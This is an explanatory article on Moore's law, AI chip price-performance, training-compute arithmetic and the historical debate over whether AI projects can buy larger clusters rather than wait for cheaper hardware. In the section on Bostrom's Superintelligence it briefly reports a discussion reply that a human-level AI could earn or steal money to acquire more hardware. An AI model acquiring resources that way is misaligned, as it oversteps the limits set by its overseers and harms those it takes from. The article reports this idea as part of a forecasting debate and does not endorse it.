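# Moore's Law in AI forecasting, and whether AI projects can escape it by buying larger clusters

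## What does Moore's law say, and how does it differ from the computing power a project can use?

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years at little extra cost. Transistors are the tiny switches a chip uses to calculate and store data. The observation dates from 1965, and engineers and planners have since used it as a rough guide to progress in computing. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) have used it too. If a machine as capable as a person needs a certain amount of computing, and computing gets cheaper at a steady rate, they can work out the year in which such a machine becomes affordable. A rival argument is that a project with a promising result need not wait for that year, because it can immediately rent or buy a hundred times more hardware. Judging between these arguments requires care with terms, because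 people use "Moore's law" for several quantities that grow at different speeds.

### What Moore observed

Gordon Moore directed research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chip maker, and later co-founded Intel. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) asked how many components, such as transistors and resistors, a manufacturer should put on one chip. A simple chip costs about the same whatever it contains, so adding components lowers the cost of each one. Past some point the cost per component rises again, because crowded chips are more likely to have defects and more of them must be thrown away. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. Moore expected this lowest-cost number to reach about 1,000 by 1970, at a tenth of the cost per component. The number had grown by "roughly a factor of two per year", and Moore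 saw no reason for that rate to change much within ten years, so he forecast 65,000 components by 1975. The evidence was thin, since Moore drew the trend line through five points dated from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) broke down the growth in components per chip by source. Since 1959 chips had become about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had packed components about 32 times more densely, which together gave a factor of 640. Growth on trend would have been a factor of about 65,000. Moore credited the remaining factor of roughly 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning layouts that wasted less of the surface. He thought such layouts could yield another factor of four at most, and so expected the doubling time to lengthen to two years by the end of the decade.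 Tuomi (2002) pointed out in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* that the definition had also changed, from the chips with the lowest cost per component in the 1965 article to the most complex chips in the 1975 talk.

Nothing in physics requires either rate. Moore told IEEE Spectrum (2015) that Moore's law was not a law "in any real respect", only an observation and a projection. How well it has held depends on which chips and years one picks. In IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*, the lithography specialist Chris Mack gives a doubling time since the early 1970s of about two years for logic chips and about 18 months for memory chips. Tuomi found a much less regular pace in Intel's own list of processors, with a doubling every 22 months in the first decade, about every 33 months after the 80386 chip of the 1980s, and about every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and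 Pentium II families.

The two-year rule is a poor guide to any particular five years, but over half a century the unevenness mostly averages out. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971. NVIDIA says its 2026 Rubin chip has 336 billion. That is 27 doublings in 55 years, or one every two years. Rubin joins two pieces of silicon in one package, but counting only one of them lengthens the doubling time by less than a month.

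### Other quantities that go by the same name

The most familiar version of Moore's law has a doubling every 18 months, a figure Moore denied ever giving. Tuomi traces it to a colleague at Intel who combined the two-year rule with the rise in clock frequency, the number of cycles a processor runs each second. Doubling every two years gives a factor of 32 in a decade, while doubling every 18 months gives about 100. Writers then applied the 18-month figure to processing power instead of transistors, then to computing power in general, and finally to its price. Mollick (2006) concluded that Moore's law is a series of different laws, each replacing the last as the industry changed.

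For AI, the price version matters most. Price-performance is the number of operations per second that one dollar of hardware provides, adjusted for inflation. It depends on the number of transistors, how designers arrange them, and how precise the arithmetic has to be, since halving the number of digits roughly doubles a chip's output. Transistor counts, price-performance and computation per chip can therefore grow at very different rates. Nvidia's P100 cost $5,700 in 2016, and its H100 cost $34,000 in 2022. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, reports that the H100 does seventeen times as much computation per dollar. Since it also costs six times as much, it does about a hundred times as much computation per chip. Doubling the number of transistors every two years would have multiplied it by eight over the same period.

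Serial speed, the speed of a single processor, is a separate measure. It limits calculations whose steps must be done one after another. For decades smaller transistors were also faster, so serial speed rose along with the transistor count, but in the 2000s it stopped keeping pace.

The total compute a project can use, where compute means computing work or the capacity to do it, depends on how many chips the project has, which Moore's law does not describe. A laboratory with one chip can double its capacity immediately by getting a second, and it can rent both. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* counts the compute a developer uses separately from the compute it owns because AI companies rent much of the compute they use.

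### How to count compute

The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one piece of arithmetic such as a single multiplication. Multiplying two numbers and adding a third takes two FLOP. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Nvidia's V100, an older AI chip, can reach 125 trillion FLOP/s. Because the numbers get so large, people in the field count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A thousand is three orders of magnitude above one.

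A cluster is a set of chips with connections between them, so that they can work on one job. If 128 chips work together for two days, they supply 256 chip-days. The job is often a training run, the computation that produces a model's parameters, which are the adjustable numbers that determine its behavior. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues give a formula for its size:

**Training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × time**

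Utilization is the share of their peak speed that chips reach in practice. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, and Epoch AI's guide to its methods, *Estimation*, puts typical utilization in large runs at 30 to 50 percent. The guide estimates the computing power used to train iGPT-L, an image model from 2020 that took roughly 2,500 V100-days. A V100 has a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP per second, so at 30 percent utilization, with 86,400 seconds in a day, the total is 2,500 × 125 trillion × 0.3 × 86,400, or 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Five years later, xAI's Grok-3 became the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10^26 FLOP, about four orders of magnitude higher.

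Inference means running a trained model. Each pass through a simple network takes about two FLOP per connection, so a language model with 100 billion connections needs about 200 billion FLOP for each token, or fragment of a word, that it writes. An answer of 500 tokens takes 10^14 FLOP, which one V100 at its peak can perform in less than a second. Training takes far more computation because the model processes trillions of tokens, and because updating the parameters roughly triples the FLOP needed per token.

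Because chips differ so much in performance, computing capacity is often measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares chips by their peak rate of 8-bit operations. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the peak rate of an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* of November 2026 estimates that the largest known AI data center has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. These figures come from specification sheets, and performance on a real job can be quite different.

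A second formula connects capacity to money:

**Bought compute = spending × operations per dollar**

An H100 cost about $26,000 in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and its peak is roughly 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. One dollar bought about 38 billion FLOP/s, and $26 million bought 1,000 chips. At 40 percent utilization, the first formula gives about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP for a 100-day run on those chips. Spending $2.6 billion on 100,000 chips raises the total to about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, well past Grok-3's threshold. These prices exclude servers, networks and buildings, which add substantially to the cost. The calculation also assumes that 100,000 chips can share a job as efficiently as 1,000.

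### Waiting and buying

With the budget fixed, only the operations per dollar can grow, and the project has to wait for them. Let D be the doubling time of price-performance. After t years a dollar buys 2^(t/D) times as much as it does today. Setting this equal to the factor k that the project wants, and solving for t, gives the waiting time:

**Waiting time = D × log2(k)**

Here log2(k) is the number of doublings in a k-fold increase. A tenfold increase takes about 3.3 doublings, and a hundredfold increase takes about 6.6. Epoch AI estimates that price-performance has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 2.3 years.

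| Factor wanted (k) | Doublings | Wait if D = 1.4 years | Wait if D = 1.7 years | Wait if D = 2.3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.4 years | 1.7 years | 2.3 years |
| 10 | 3.3 | 4.7 years | 5.6 years | 7.6 years |
| 100 | 6.6 | 9.3 years | 11.3 years | 15.3 years |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 14.0 years | 16.9 years | 22.9 years |

The case for buying a larger cluster is that multiplying a budget by 100 provides today the computing power that a project on a constant budget will have in about 11.3 years. Each further tenfold increase in computing power takes another 5.6 years on a constant budget, but buying it immediately costs ten times as much as the previous increase. A large company can go from $10 million to $1 billion, but the next factor of 100 takes the bill to $100 billion.

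Waiting can make sense when the budget is fixed. *Empirical Evidence Against the Longest Training Run* describes Epoch AI's 2022 model of a developer with a set budget and a deadline. Starting later gets the developer cheaper hardware but leaves less time for training. Suppose the developer buys chips once and runs them until the deadline. Total compute is then proportional to 2^(S/D) × (T − S), where S is the starting date, T is the deadline and D is the doubling time. It is greatest when T − S equals D divided by 0.69, which is about two and a half years if D is 1.7 years. A developer with a deadline ten years away would therefore do best to wait about seven and a half years before buying. The forecasters who told AI to wait for Moore's law reasoned similarly, and their conclusion follows as long as nobody can raise the budget.

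Suppose two projects each spend $10 million a year on chips, and one raises its budget to $1 billion and keeps it there. The compute it buys increases a hundredfold in the year of the change. In every later year, both projects' purchases of compute grow by 49 percent, the rate at which price-performance improves, so the ratio between them stays at 100. The larger budget therefore raises the project's level of compute without changing its later growth rate. On a chart with a logarithmic scale, the two projects follow parallel lines, with the larger one 11.3 years ahead.

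In a forecast, a one-time increase in spending brings every date forward by the same number of years, but no earlier than the present. If a capability needs 100 times the compute that $10 million buys today, the richer project can reach it immediately. If it needs 10,000 times what $10 million buys today, the richer project must wait 11.3 years and the other project 22.6.

The compute a project can buy grows each year by the growth factor of its spending times that of price-performance, so to keep outpacing the price trend, its spending has to grow every year. The compute in the largest language-model training runs has increased about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. That is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, compared with 0.17 for price-performance. If run length and utilization stayed constant, a project would have to multiply its spending by about 3.4 each year to keep up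 that pace on today's price trend. Starting from $10 million, it would need around $1.3 billion after four years and well over $150 billion after eight.

Escaping Moore's law can thus mean two things. One is that a single project makes the hundredfold jump, which may be possible if it can find the money and the chips and use them all on the same problem. The other is that AI projects taken together keep increasing their spending faster than chips get cheaper. A single project's jump would not show whether they can do this, or for how many years.

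## Why did early forecasters date AI by Moore's law, and who argued that a project could buy its way ahead?

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, describe how forecasters usually derived a date for AI from Moore's law. The first premise is that hardware will keep improving exponentially, so more processing power than a human brain has will be cheap within several decades. The second is that programmers will then probably need at most two more decades to write software with roughly human abilities. The conclusion is that human-level AI should exist before 2060. Shulman and Sandberg attribute versions of this argument to Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and to Ray Solomonoff and Vernor Vinge.

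The date depends on when computing becomes cheap, which can be much later than when the first machine of the required power is built. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) wrote that the largest supercomputers cost tens of millions of dollars and were within a factor of a hundred of his estimate for the brain, and he expected their successors to pass it within a decade. But he saw no reason to use such a machine to imitate one person when millions of people were available and physicists needed it for simulations that nothing else could run. "AI research must wait for the power to become more affordable," he wrote. He thought machines with human abilities would make economic sense when their "brains" cost about $1,000.

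### Brain estimates and the dates they gave

Moravec started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because its function was well known and robot-vision programs did similar work. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina took a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so scaling up gives 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 operations per second, for the whole brain.

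Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue played chess at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Nobody had measured that fraction, so the comparison is weak support for the estimate.

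In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used Moravec's figure as a lower bound and got an upper bound by counting signals between neurons. He assumed 10^11 neurons with 5,000 connections each, 100 signals per second along each connection, and 5 bits per signal, which comes to roughly 10^17 operations per second. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second, and Bostrom assumed that this speed would double every 12 months or every 18 months.

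| Estimate for the brain | Increase over 1997 | Doublings | Bostrom's date, 12-month doubling | Bostrom's date, 18-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 operations per second | 67-fold | 6 | 2004 | 2008 |
| 10^17 operations per second | 67,000-fold | 16 | 2015 | 2024 |

These dates are for the world's best supercomputers. Bostrom thought AI researchers might have to wait up to ten years longer for comparable machines, depending on their funding. Moravec expected home computers to reach 10^14 operations per second before 2030.

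Even large errors in the brain estimate move such dates by only a few years, because it takes 3.3 doublings to make up each factor of ten. Anders Sandberg estimated 10^16 by counting links between groups of neurons in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), a published exchange in which Moravec also answered the economist Robin Hanson. That is a hundred times Moravec's figure, but it delays the date by less than seven years if computing power doubles every year, or by ten if it doubles every 18 months.

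The predicted hardware dates were fairly accurate. Bostrom noted in a postscript that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second by October 2005. Hardware also reached the upper bound within the predicted window. A hundred H100s, which cost $3.4 million at the 2022 price, can together perform up to about 10^17 operations per second with 16-bit numbers. Moravec's date for home computers looks about right too. Foresight Institute's *HEPP human equivalent processing power* (2009) reported graphics chips that offered a couple of trillion operations per second for about $500, so about $25,000 worth would have matched his estimate. In 2025, $1,000 spent on H100s bought nearly 40 percent of the computing power he estimated, and data center chips cost more per operation than those for home computers. The comparison is rough because Moravec counted general-purpose instructions,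 not low-precision arithmetic.

Bostrom's software forecast did worse. He expected neuroscientists to know enough about the brain's learning rules and initial structure by about 2012 for programmers to copy them, and called this "a wild guess". He also doubted that backpropagation, which trains neural networks by passing errors backward through them, would work well beyond a few thousand neurons, but developers now use it to train the largest language models. By 2008 he saw no major breakthrough in general AI and gave less than even odds that superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, would arrive by 2033. The first premise of the hardware argument had held up, but the existence of a brain-scale supercomputer had not been enough to produce the software. This does not refute the second premise, because its two decades begin only when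 such computing is cheap.

### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec argued that AI had progressed slowly since the 1950s, while hardware advanced steadily, because AI researchers had not been getting the faster hardware. Computer power grew a hundred thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to an AI program stayed near 1 MIPS. The prices below come from his 1998 paper and from Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*.

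| Period | Typical machine in AI research | Approximate price | MIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | a few million dollars | a good fraction of 1 |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | $1 million | just under 1 |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | about 1 |
| 1990 | low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 |

Until 1990, researchers took almost all the benefit of Moore's law as lower prices. Military funding had paid for large machines after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, but it declined sharply at the end of the Vietnam War. When money returned in the early 1980s, more research groups shared it. Moravec also blamed habit and a lingering opinion that the early machines should have been powerful enough. By 1990, 1 MIPS cost no more than a cheap personal computer, and researchers had no need for lower prices. The gains then went into computing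 power, which reached 30 MIPS per program by 1994 and 500 by 1998. In those years, programs began to recognize speech and robots drove across the country.

From the 1960s to 1990, operations per dollar rose several thousandfold, but spending per program fell by about as much, so the compute available to each program barely changed. Forecasters can therefore use Moore's law to date AI only if they also make an assumption about budgets. In computer chess, budgets held up because computer companies lent programmers their best machines for the publicity, and the top programs ran on supercomputers or on special chips of comparable power.

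Moravec's evidence that hardware determined the pace of progress is weaker. Hanson objected that chess, vision and speech were fields many AI researchers had avoided because they thought processing speed was the obstacle there. Those researchers had chosen problems they believed needed more encoded knowledge, where faster machines might help little. Moravec answered that most human intuition is unconscious and requires trillions of operations per second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. His answer implies that a project could have the computing power and still lack the knowledge.

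### Early proposals to buy the computing

Moravec first wanted to buy the hardware. In 1974 he estimated that the brain performs about 10^12 operations per second, a million times what AI computers could do. Intel had begun to put a whole computer on a chip, and Moravec thought a project on the scale of the Apollo program could connect a million of them in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. Researchers would develop their algorithms on the machine as it grew. By the end of the 1970s he could see that no such program was coming, and he hoped instead for spending like that of the nuclear weapons laboratories, which might produce the machine in 20 years. By the mid-1980s he had given up on that too, and only then began to estimate when a $10,000 computer would be powerful enough, which he put at 2020 or 2030.

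He had also hoped that prices would fall much faster. Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, proposed a million small computers at $1,000 each and described a network to connect them. He expected their cost to fall a thousandfold in ten years, which would bring the total from a billion dollars to a million. By his later figures, a million dollars bought about a hundred 1-MIPS workstations in the mid-1980s.

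In 1997 Bostrom concluded that even massive extra funding would bring only a "very modest increase" in computing power in the short term. He based this on the price of a 3-teraops machine that the US government had ordered for $94 million, which would have twice the power of the existing record holder. At the same price per operation, the 100 teraops of Moravec's estimate would have cost about $3 billion, far beyond any AI laboratory but comparable to what Moravec had wanted from an Apollo program. In a postscript of 2000, after IBM announced a computer that would get its power from many processors working in parallel, Bostrom wrote that the relevant quantity was how much computing $100 million could buy.

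Hanson and Moravec discussed a way to get ahead without new money. If hardware sets the pace, Hanson asked, why not give supercomputers to a few researchers and fire the rest? Moravec agreed that giving all the equipment to 1 percent of the sites would have raised computing power per site a hundredfold, worth about seven years of hardware progress. But he thought the political fallout would have cut funding by 90 percent. Hanson replied that the favored few would still be better off, and by Moravec's figures each would have had ten times as much computing power.

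Moravec then gave an example in which a thousand researchers each cost $100,000 a year and each have a 100-MIPS workstation that costs the same. The price of computing halves every year, so each researcher has brain-scale hardware in year 20. If the funder keeps only ten researchers, each can have a $10 million-a-year supercomputer and reaches brain-scale hardware in year 14. Moravec doubted that ten people could do the necessary trial and error in that time, because "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". Hanson answered that the model needed an estimate of how the rate of successful trials depends on the number of researchers and the amount of computing. He noted that if adding researchers never became less effective, the best plan would be to stop research now and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

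Moravec's experience with a parallel computer was also discouraging. Several AI laboratories had received a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors. In 1992 he tried about half a dozen ways of running his robot-mapping program on one, but the processors communicated so slowly that he never got more than about 40 MIPS, which two of the workstations on his desk could have matched.

By the early 2000s, the argument that a project could buy its way ahead no longer depended on a national program or on taking computers from other researchers. The newer argument was that an important result would attract the money for a larger cluster, whereas Moravec's Apollo plan would have needed the money at the start.

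### When the missing piece is software

John McCarthy, a founder of AI research and Moravec's adviser, doubted that hardware was the main obstacle. McCarthy (1976), in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, wrote that current ideas might fail even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times what Moravec considered necessary. He also thought a good enough program might reach human-level intelligence on existing computers. But he allowed that the shortest path to AI might include Moravec's millionfold increase.

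In a 2010 conference talk, Shulman and Sandberg asked what would follow if McCarthy's side was right. Sandberg (2010) summarized the talk in *Why early singularities are softer*. Critics of the hardware argument usually attack its second premise, since having powerful hardware does not mean knowing how to program an AI. Shulman and Sandberg found that better hardware had helped in chess, text processing and computer vision, but that better software often brought bigger improvements. Since 1970 hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without a comparable rise in machine intelligence. One explanation is that AI depends on rare insights and on experiments that must be done in sequence, so 10,000 researchers working for one year are unlikely to match 1,000 working for ten. But the billionfold figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because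 by Moravec's account hardly any of the growth before 1990 reached AI programs.

They then consider two cases. In the first, hardware is the bottleneck, so researchers will build the first human-level AI as soon as they can afford a large enough computer, and it will take up nearly all their computing power. They will not be able to run many more copies, or a much faster one, until hardware improves. Any intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems, will therefore start out no faster than Moore's law or its successor.

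If software is the bottleneck instead, hardware keeps improving past the level that human-level AI needs, and spare capacity accumulates while researchers look for the missing ideas. Once they find them, they can immediately run many copies of the AI, or faster or larger versions. Sandberg called this spare capacity a hardware overhang. At the recent rate of one doubling every 1.7 years, a ten-year software delay would let the same budget run about 60 copies instead of one. The transition should therefore be gradual if the software arrives soon and abrupt if it arrives late. Sandberg thought it hard to argue coherently for a transition that is both late and smooth.

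The first branch assumes that creating an AI takes about as much computing as running it. Moravec had already described a different arrangement in 1998, in which factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's, would do the training and each robot would receive a copy of the result. A project with just enough hardware for such training could run about a thousand copies as soon as it finished, so a hardware bottleneck in training can leave a large surplus of hardware for running the AI.

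The conditional also led to advice about how fast to develop AI. Sandberg considered a late, abrupt transition dangerous because society would have little time to prepare and competitors would have reason to neglect safety. The remedies he discussed included removing software obstacles early and even slowing Moore's law, though he thought both would be very hard. Others argued for advancing AI as quickly as possible, so that the smartest systems would always occupy much of the world's hardware and no large reserve of unused hardware could build up. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from If Anyone Builds It, rejects this as suicidal because researchers are too far from knowing how to make such systems safe. The case for an intelligence explosion does not depend on the hardware argument, since Muehlhauser (2012) made it without assuming that Moore's law would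 continue or that hardware determines progress in software.

### Would the project not already have bought the hardware?

Bostrom returned to the subject in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he asked how quickly an AI might go from human level to far beyond it. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 6*, a discussion post by the AI researcher Katja Grace for a reading group on the book, gives his formula:

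**Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance**

Optimization power is the effort that people, and later the AI itself, put into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter. Bostrom thought that recalcitrance might be low for hardware, because a project could expand its hardware by orders of magnitude just by buying more. Optimization power would rise too, since a human-level system would attract interest and investment. He concluded that the transition would probably take between minutes and years, though he did not exclude decades.

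This is compatible with what he wrote in 1997, though it seems to say the opposite, because the two claims concern different starting points. In 1997 he asked how far money could push the world's largest computer, which already cost tens of millions of dollars. A project that runs on a small part of the world's hardware has much more room to grow. The purchase claim also adds to Shulman and Sandberg's 2010 argument. Their hardware-limited project uses all the hardware it can afford, but a striking result may let it afford more, and it can then grow abruptly even if it had no spare capacity before.

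Grace doubted that a project would reach human level with so much room left to add hardware. If hardware is cheap and helpful, and can partly substitute for good software, developers should already be using a lot of it. Buying more does not require human-level intelligence, so she expected projects to do it before they reached that level. She added that an overhang is a one-off gain. Continued growth in hardware could keep helping, but it helps every other software project too.

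One participant in the discussion offered two replies. The first was that a project's ability to use its resources might jump. If the right algorithm is very different from everything before it, extra hardware may be useless until someone finds that algorithm and valuable immediately afterward. The participant acknowledged that the overhang cannot explain the sudden insight this reply depends on. The second reply was that a human-level AI could earn or steal money for more hardware. Such money, like money from investors, would matter to a project of "9 men in a basement" but hardly to a government program that already had a vast budget.

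Past projects could help settle the disagreement by showing how much computing each used just before its important result, compared with what a rich backer could have bought, and whether earlier versions had improved with more hardware. If they had, backers had a reason to pay sooner, and Grace's objection is strong. If extra hardware had done nothing until a new method appeared, a sudden hundredfold purchase is more plausible. Running the same program unchanged on the larger cluster would also help, because improvements to the program made during the expansion could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of the hardware.

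Computer chess fits Grace's expectation. Programmers knew that speed helped and sought the fastest machines they could get, and ratings rose steadily over forty years, from beginner to world champion. A small team of students at Carnegie Mellon built Deep Thought. Even with IBM's backing, it took about ten more years for the scaled-up version, Deep Blue, to beat Kasparov. Mainstream AI before 1990 fits her view less well. Computing power per program barely increased for thirty years, partly because researchers lacked money and partly because many did not believe that more power would help.

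## How fast is computing getting cheaper now?

Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of the AI chips companies bought rose about 49 percent a year between 2023 and 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. At 49 percent a year, it doubles every 1.7 years. In November 2026 Epoch AI still gave this as the current rate, although its data stop at the end of 2025 because later sales estimates are incomplete.

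For each quarter, Epoch AI divides the combined performance of the chips sold by their combined price:

**Performance per dollar = sum of (performance × units sold) / sum of (price × units sold)**

The calculations cover 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and the Chinese designer Cambricon. Each chip is weighted by the money spent on it, so the average mostly reflects Nvidia's products.

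Performance here means a chip's peak operations per second, taken from its specification sheet and multiplied by the number of bits in each number. A chip that performs twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers gets the same score in both formats. The measure therefore cancels most of the gain from using shorter numbers.

Epoch AI uses one representative purchase price per chip, close to what buyers paid when the chip first shipped in volume. The only exception is the H100, whose price falls from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. All amounts are in 2025 dollars; without the inflation adjustment, the growth rate would be 45 percent. The data exclude rental prices, which rose in 2026.

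Google and Amazon design their own chips and pay only what their manufacturing partners charge, while Nvidia's customers also pay for Nvidia's profit. Partly for this reason, Google's TPU v6e gives 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, while Nvidia's GB300 gives only 2.3 times as much. An outside project could not get a TPU v6e at Google's cost. But a project that bought H100s in early 2023 and GB300s in late 2025 got 2.9 times as much performance per dollar from the GB300s, an improvement of 47 percent a year. The overall estimate is therefore a fair guide for outside buyers too.

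### One large step in three years

The improvement was very uneven. From 2023 to mid-2024, performance per dollar rose by only 6 percent a year. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips after the H100's. The averages below are calculated from Epoch AI's quarterly figures, on a scale where an H100 at its 2025 price equals 1.

| Quarter | Average performance per dollar | Blackwell's share of spending |
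|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 0.92 | 0% |
| Q2 2024 | 0.98 | 0% |
| Q4 2024 | 1.29 | 20% |
| Q2 2025 | 1.96 | 60% |
| Q3 2025 | 2.27 | 72% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.32 | 79% |

The 49 percent comes from a trend line through twelve quarters that include only one change of chip generation. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives 40 percent a year. By the end of 2025 the average had almost stopped rising, because most spending was already on Blackwell chips. The next jump depends on how soon buyers move to Nvidia's Rubin chips and what Nvidia charges for them.

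A longer comparison gives nearly the same rate. Nvidia's GB300, from 2025, has roughly 200 times the performance of its P100, from 2016, and costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation. Performance per dollar therefore rose about 37-fold in nine years, or 49 percent a year. Performance per chip grew by about 80 percent a year.

### Why other estimates are lower

Older estimates of how long performance per dollar takes to double ranged from 1.5 to 4.4 years. To narrow this range, Epoch AI combined two datasets into one of 470 graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that does most AI work, released between 2006 and 2021. In that dataset, performance per dollar grew 33 percent a year, doubling every 2.46 years. Epoch AI concluded that a doubling time below two years was implausible given the data, but its later estimate for 2023 to 2025 is below two years.

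In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) collected data on 102 Nvidia data-center GPUs released since the mid-2000s. Performance per dollar with 16-bit numbers rose 41 percent a year, or 50 percent counting sparsity, a feature that doubles a chip's theoretical speed when at least two of every four numbers are zero.

| Estimate | Chips | Number format | Growth per year | Doubling time |
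|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2006–2021 | 470 GPUs | 32-bit | 33% | 2.5 years |
| The same, GPUs used in machine learning | 26 | 32-bit | 40% | 2.1 years |
| The same, best value in each month | 57 | 32-bit | 26% | 2.9 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2007–2025 | Nvidia data-center GPUs | 32-bit | 31% | 2.5 years |
| The same | Nvidia data-center GPUs | 16-bit | 41% | 2.0 years |
| The same, with sparsity | Nvidia data-center GPUs | 16-bit | 50% | 1.7 years |
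| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | 24 chips, weighted by spending | Adjusted for bits | 49% | 1.7 years |

Number format accounts for much of the disagreement. With 32-bit numbers, Del Sozzo and colleagues get almost the same rate as the study of 470 GPUs, even though they chose different chips and years. Progress has been faster in the shorter formats that AI uses, where Nvidia has put most of its effort.

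The measured rate also depends on which chips are counted and how they are weighted. The study of 470 GPUs gives a model that hardly anyone bought as much weight as a bestseller. GPUs that AI researchers used improved faster than the rest, but Epoch AI suspected that this was partly because laboratories had moved to better GPU models over time. Similarly, an average weighted by spending rises when buyers switch to a better chip, even if that chip has been on sale for a year. Such an average is a reasonable measure of what a project's money will buy, but a less reliable sign of how fast engineers are improving the technology.

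Prices are the weakest part of the data. Nvidia usually publishes no official price for its best data-center chips, and large customers negotiate their own. Del Sozzo and colleagues had to leave about a third of their GPUs out of the price analysis. They also didn't adjust launch prices for inflation, which would have added two or three percentage points to their rates.

A hundredfold improvement takes 11.3 years at the newest rate, 13.5 years at the 16-bit rate from Del Sozzo and colleagues, and 16.3 years at the rate for the 470 GPUs.

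### Where the gains came from

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has presented a far higher figure, a thousandfold gain in eight years. He compares the P100, which performs 19 trillion 16-bit operations per second, with the 2024 B200, which performs 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second using sparsity. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider the comparison misleading because it mixes number formats, but it helps separate the sources of improvement.

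| Source of improvement, P100 to B200 | Approximate factor |
|---|---|
| Numbers with 4 bits instead of 16 | 4 |
| Sparsity | 2 |
| More transistors, if their number doubles every two years | 16 |
| Everything else, mainly circuits for matrix arithmetic | 8 |

The matrix circuits are built to multiply tables of numbers, which is most of what neural networks do. An ordinary GPU core multiplies two numbers and adds a third in each clock cycle. Nvidia's first Tensor Core, introduced in 2017, did 64 of these steps in one cycle, enough to multiply two four-by-four tables and add a third. Together with the 16-bit circuits Nvidia had added a year earlier, Tensor Cores raised 16-bit performance about tenfold. Designers can make that change from general to specialized circuits only once. They have since built Tensor Cores that handle larger tables, but these need more transistors.

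Nvidia also freed space by cutting back the circuits for 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations use and AI does not need. Its 2025 B300 chip has so few of these circuits left that AMD's best chip of that year is 63 times faster at 64-bit work. Nvidia has little left to gain from further cuts.

Chips calculate faster with shorter numbers because the circuits take up less space and each number needs less memory. But 4-bit numbers can be halved in length only twice more, to 2 bits and then to 1, and each halving makes calculations less accurate because it leaves fewer possible values. A 4-bit number can take 16 different values, and a 2-bit number only four.

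Part of the gain in Epoch AI's bit-adjusted comparison still comes from 4-bit arithmetic. The B300, which belongs to the same generation as the GB300, performs 14,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second but only 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations, so halving the bits about triples the speed instead of doubling it. When speed is multiplied by the number of bits, the B300 scores about 184 times as high as the P100 in the 4-bit format and 118 times as high in the 8-bit format. For work that needs 8 bits, the 37-fold gain per dollar would shrink to about 24-fold, or 42 percent a year.

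Chips have also become larger and hotter. The power rating of Nvidia's best data-center GPU rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 watts in 2025. Nvidia's chips are now about as large as manufacturing equipment can print in one piece, so since Blackwell the company has joined two pieces in one package. It could join more, but two pieces need twice as much silicon, so joining them raises performance per chip much more than performance per dollar. The launch price of the year's top GPU rose 23 percent a year.

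Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the trends will continue at these rates, because reduced precision and multi-piece chips are short-term solutions that may soon bring smaller gains. A cut in Nvidia's profit margin could still make computing much cheaper, but only once. Of the sources in the table, only the growing number of transistors has delivered gains for decades.

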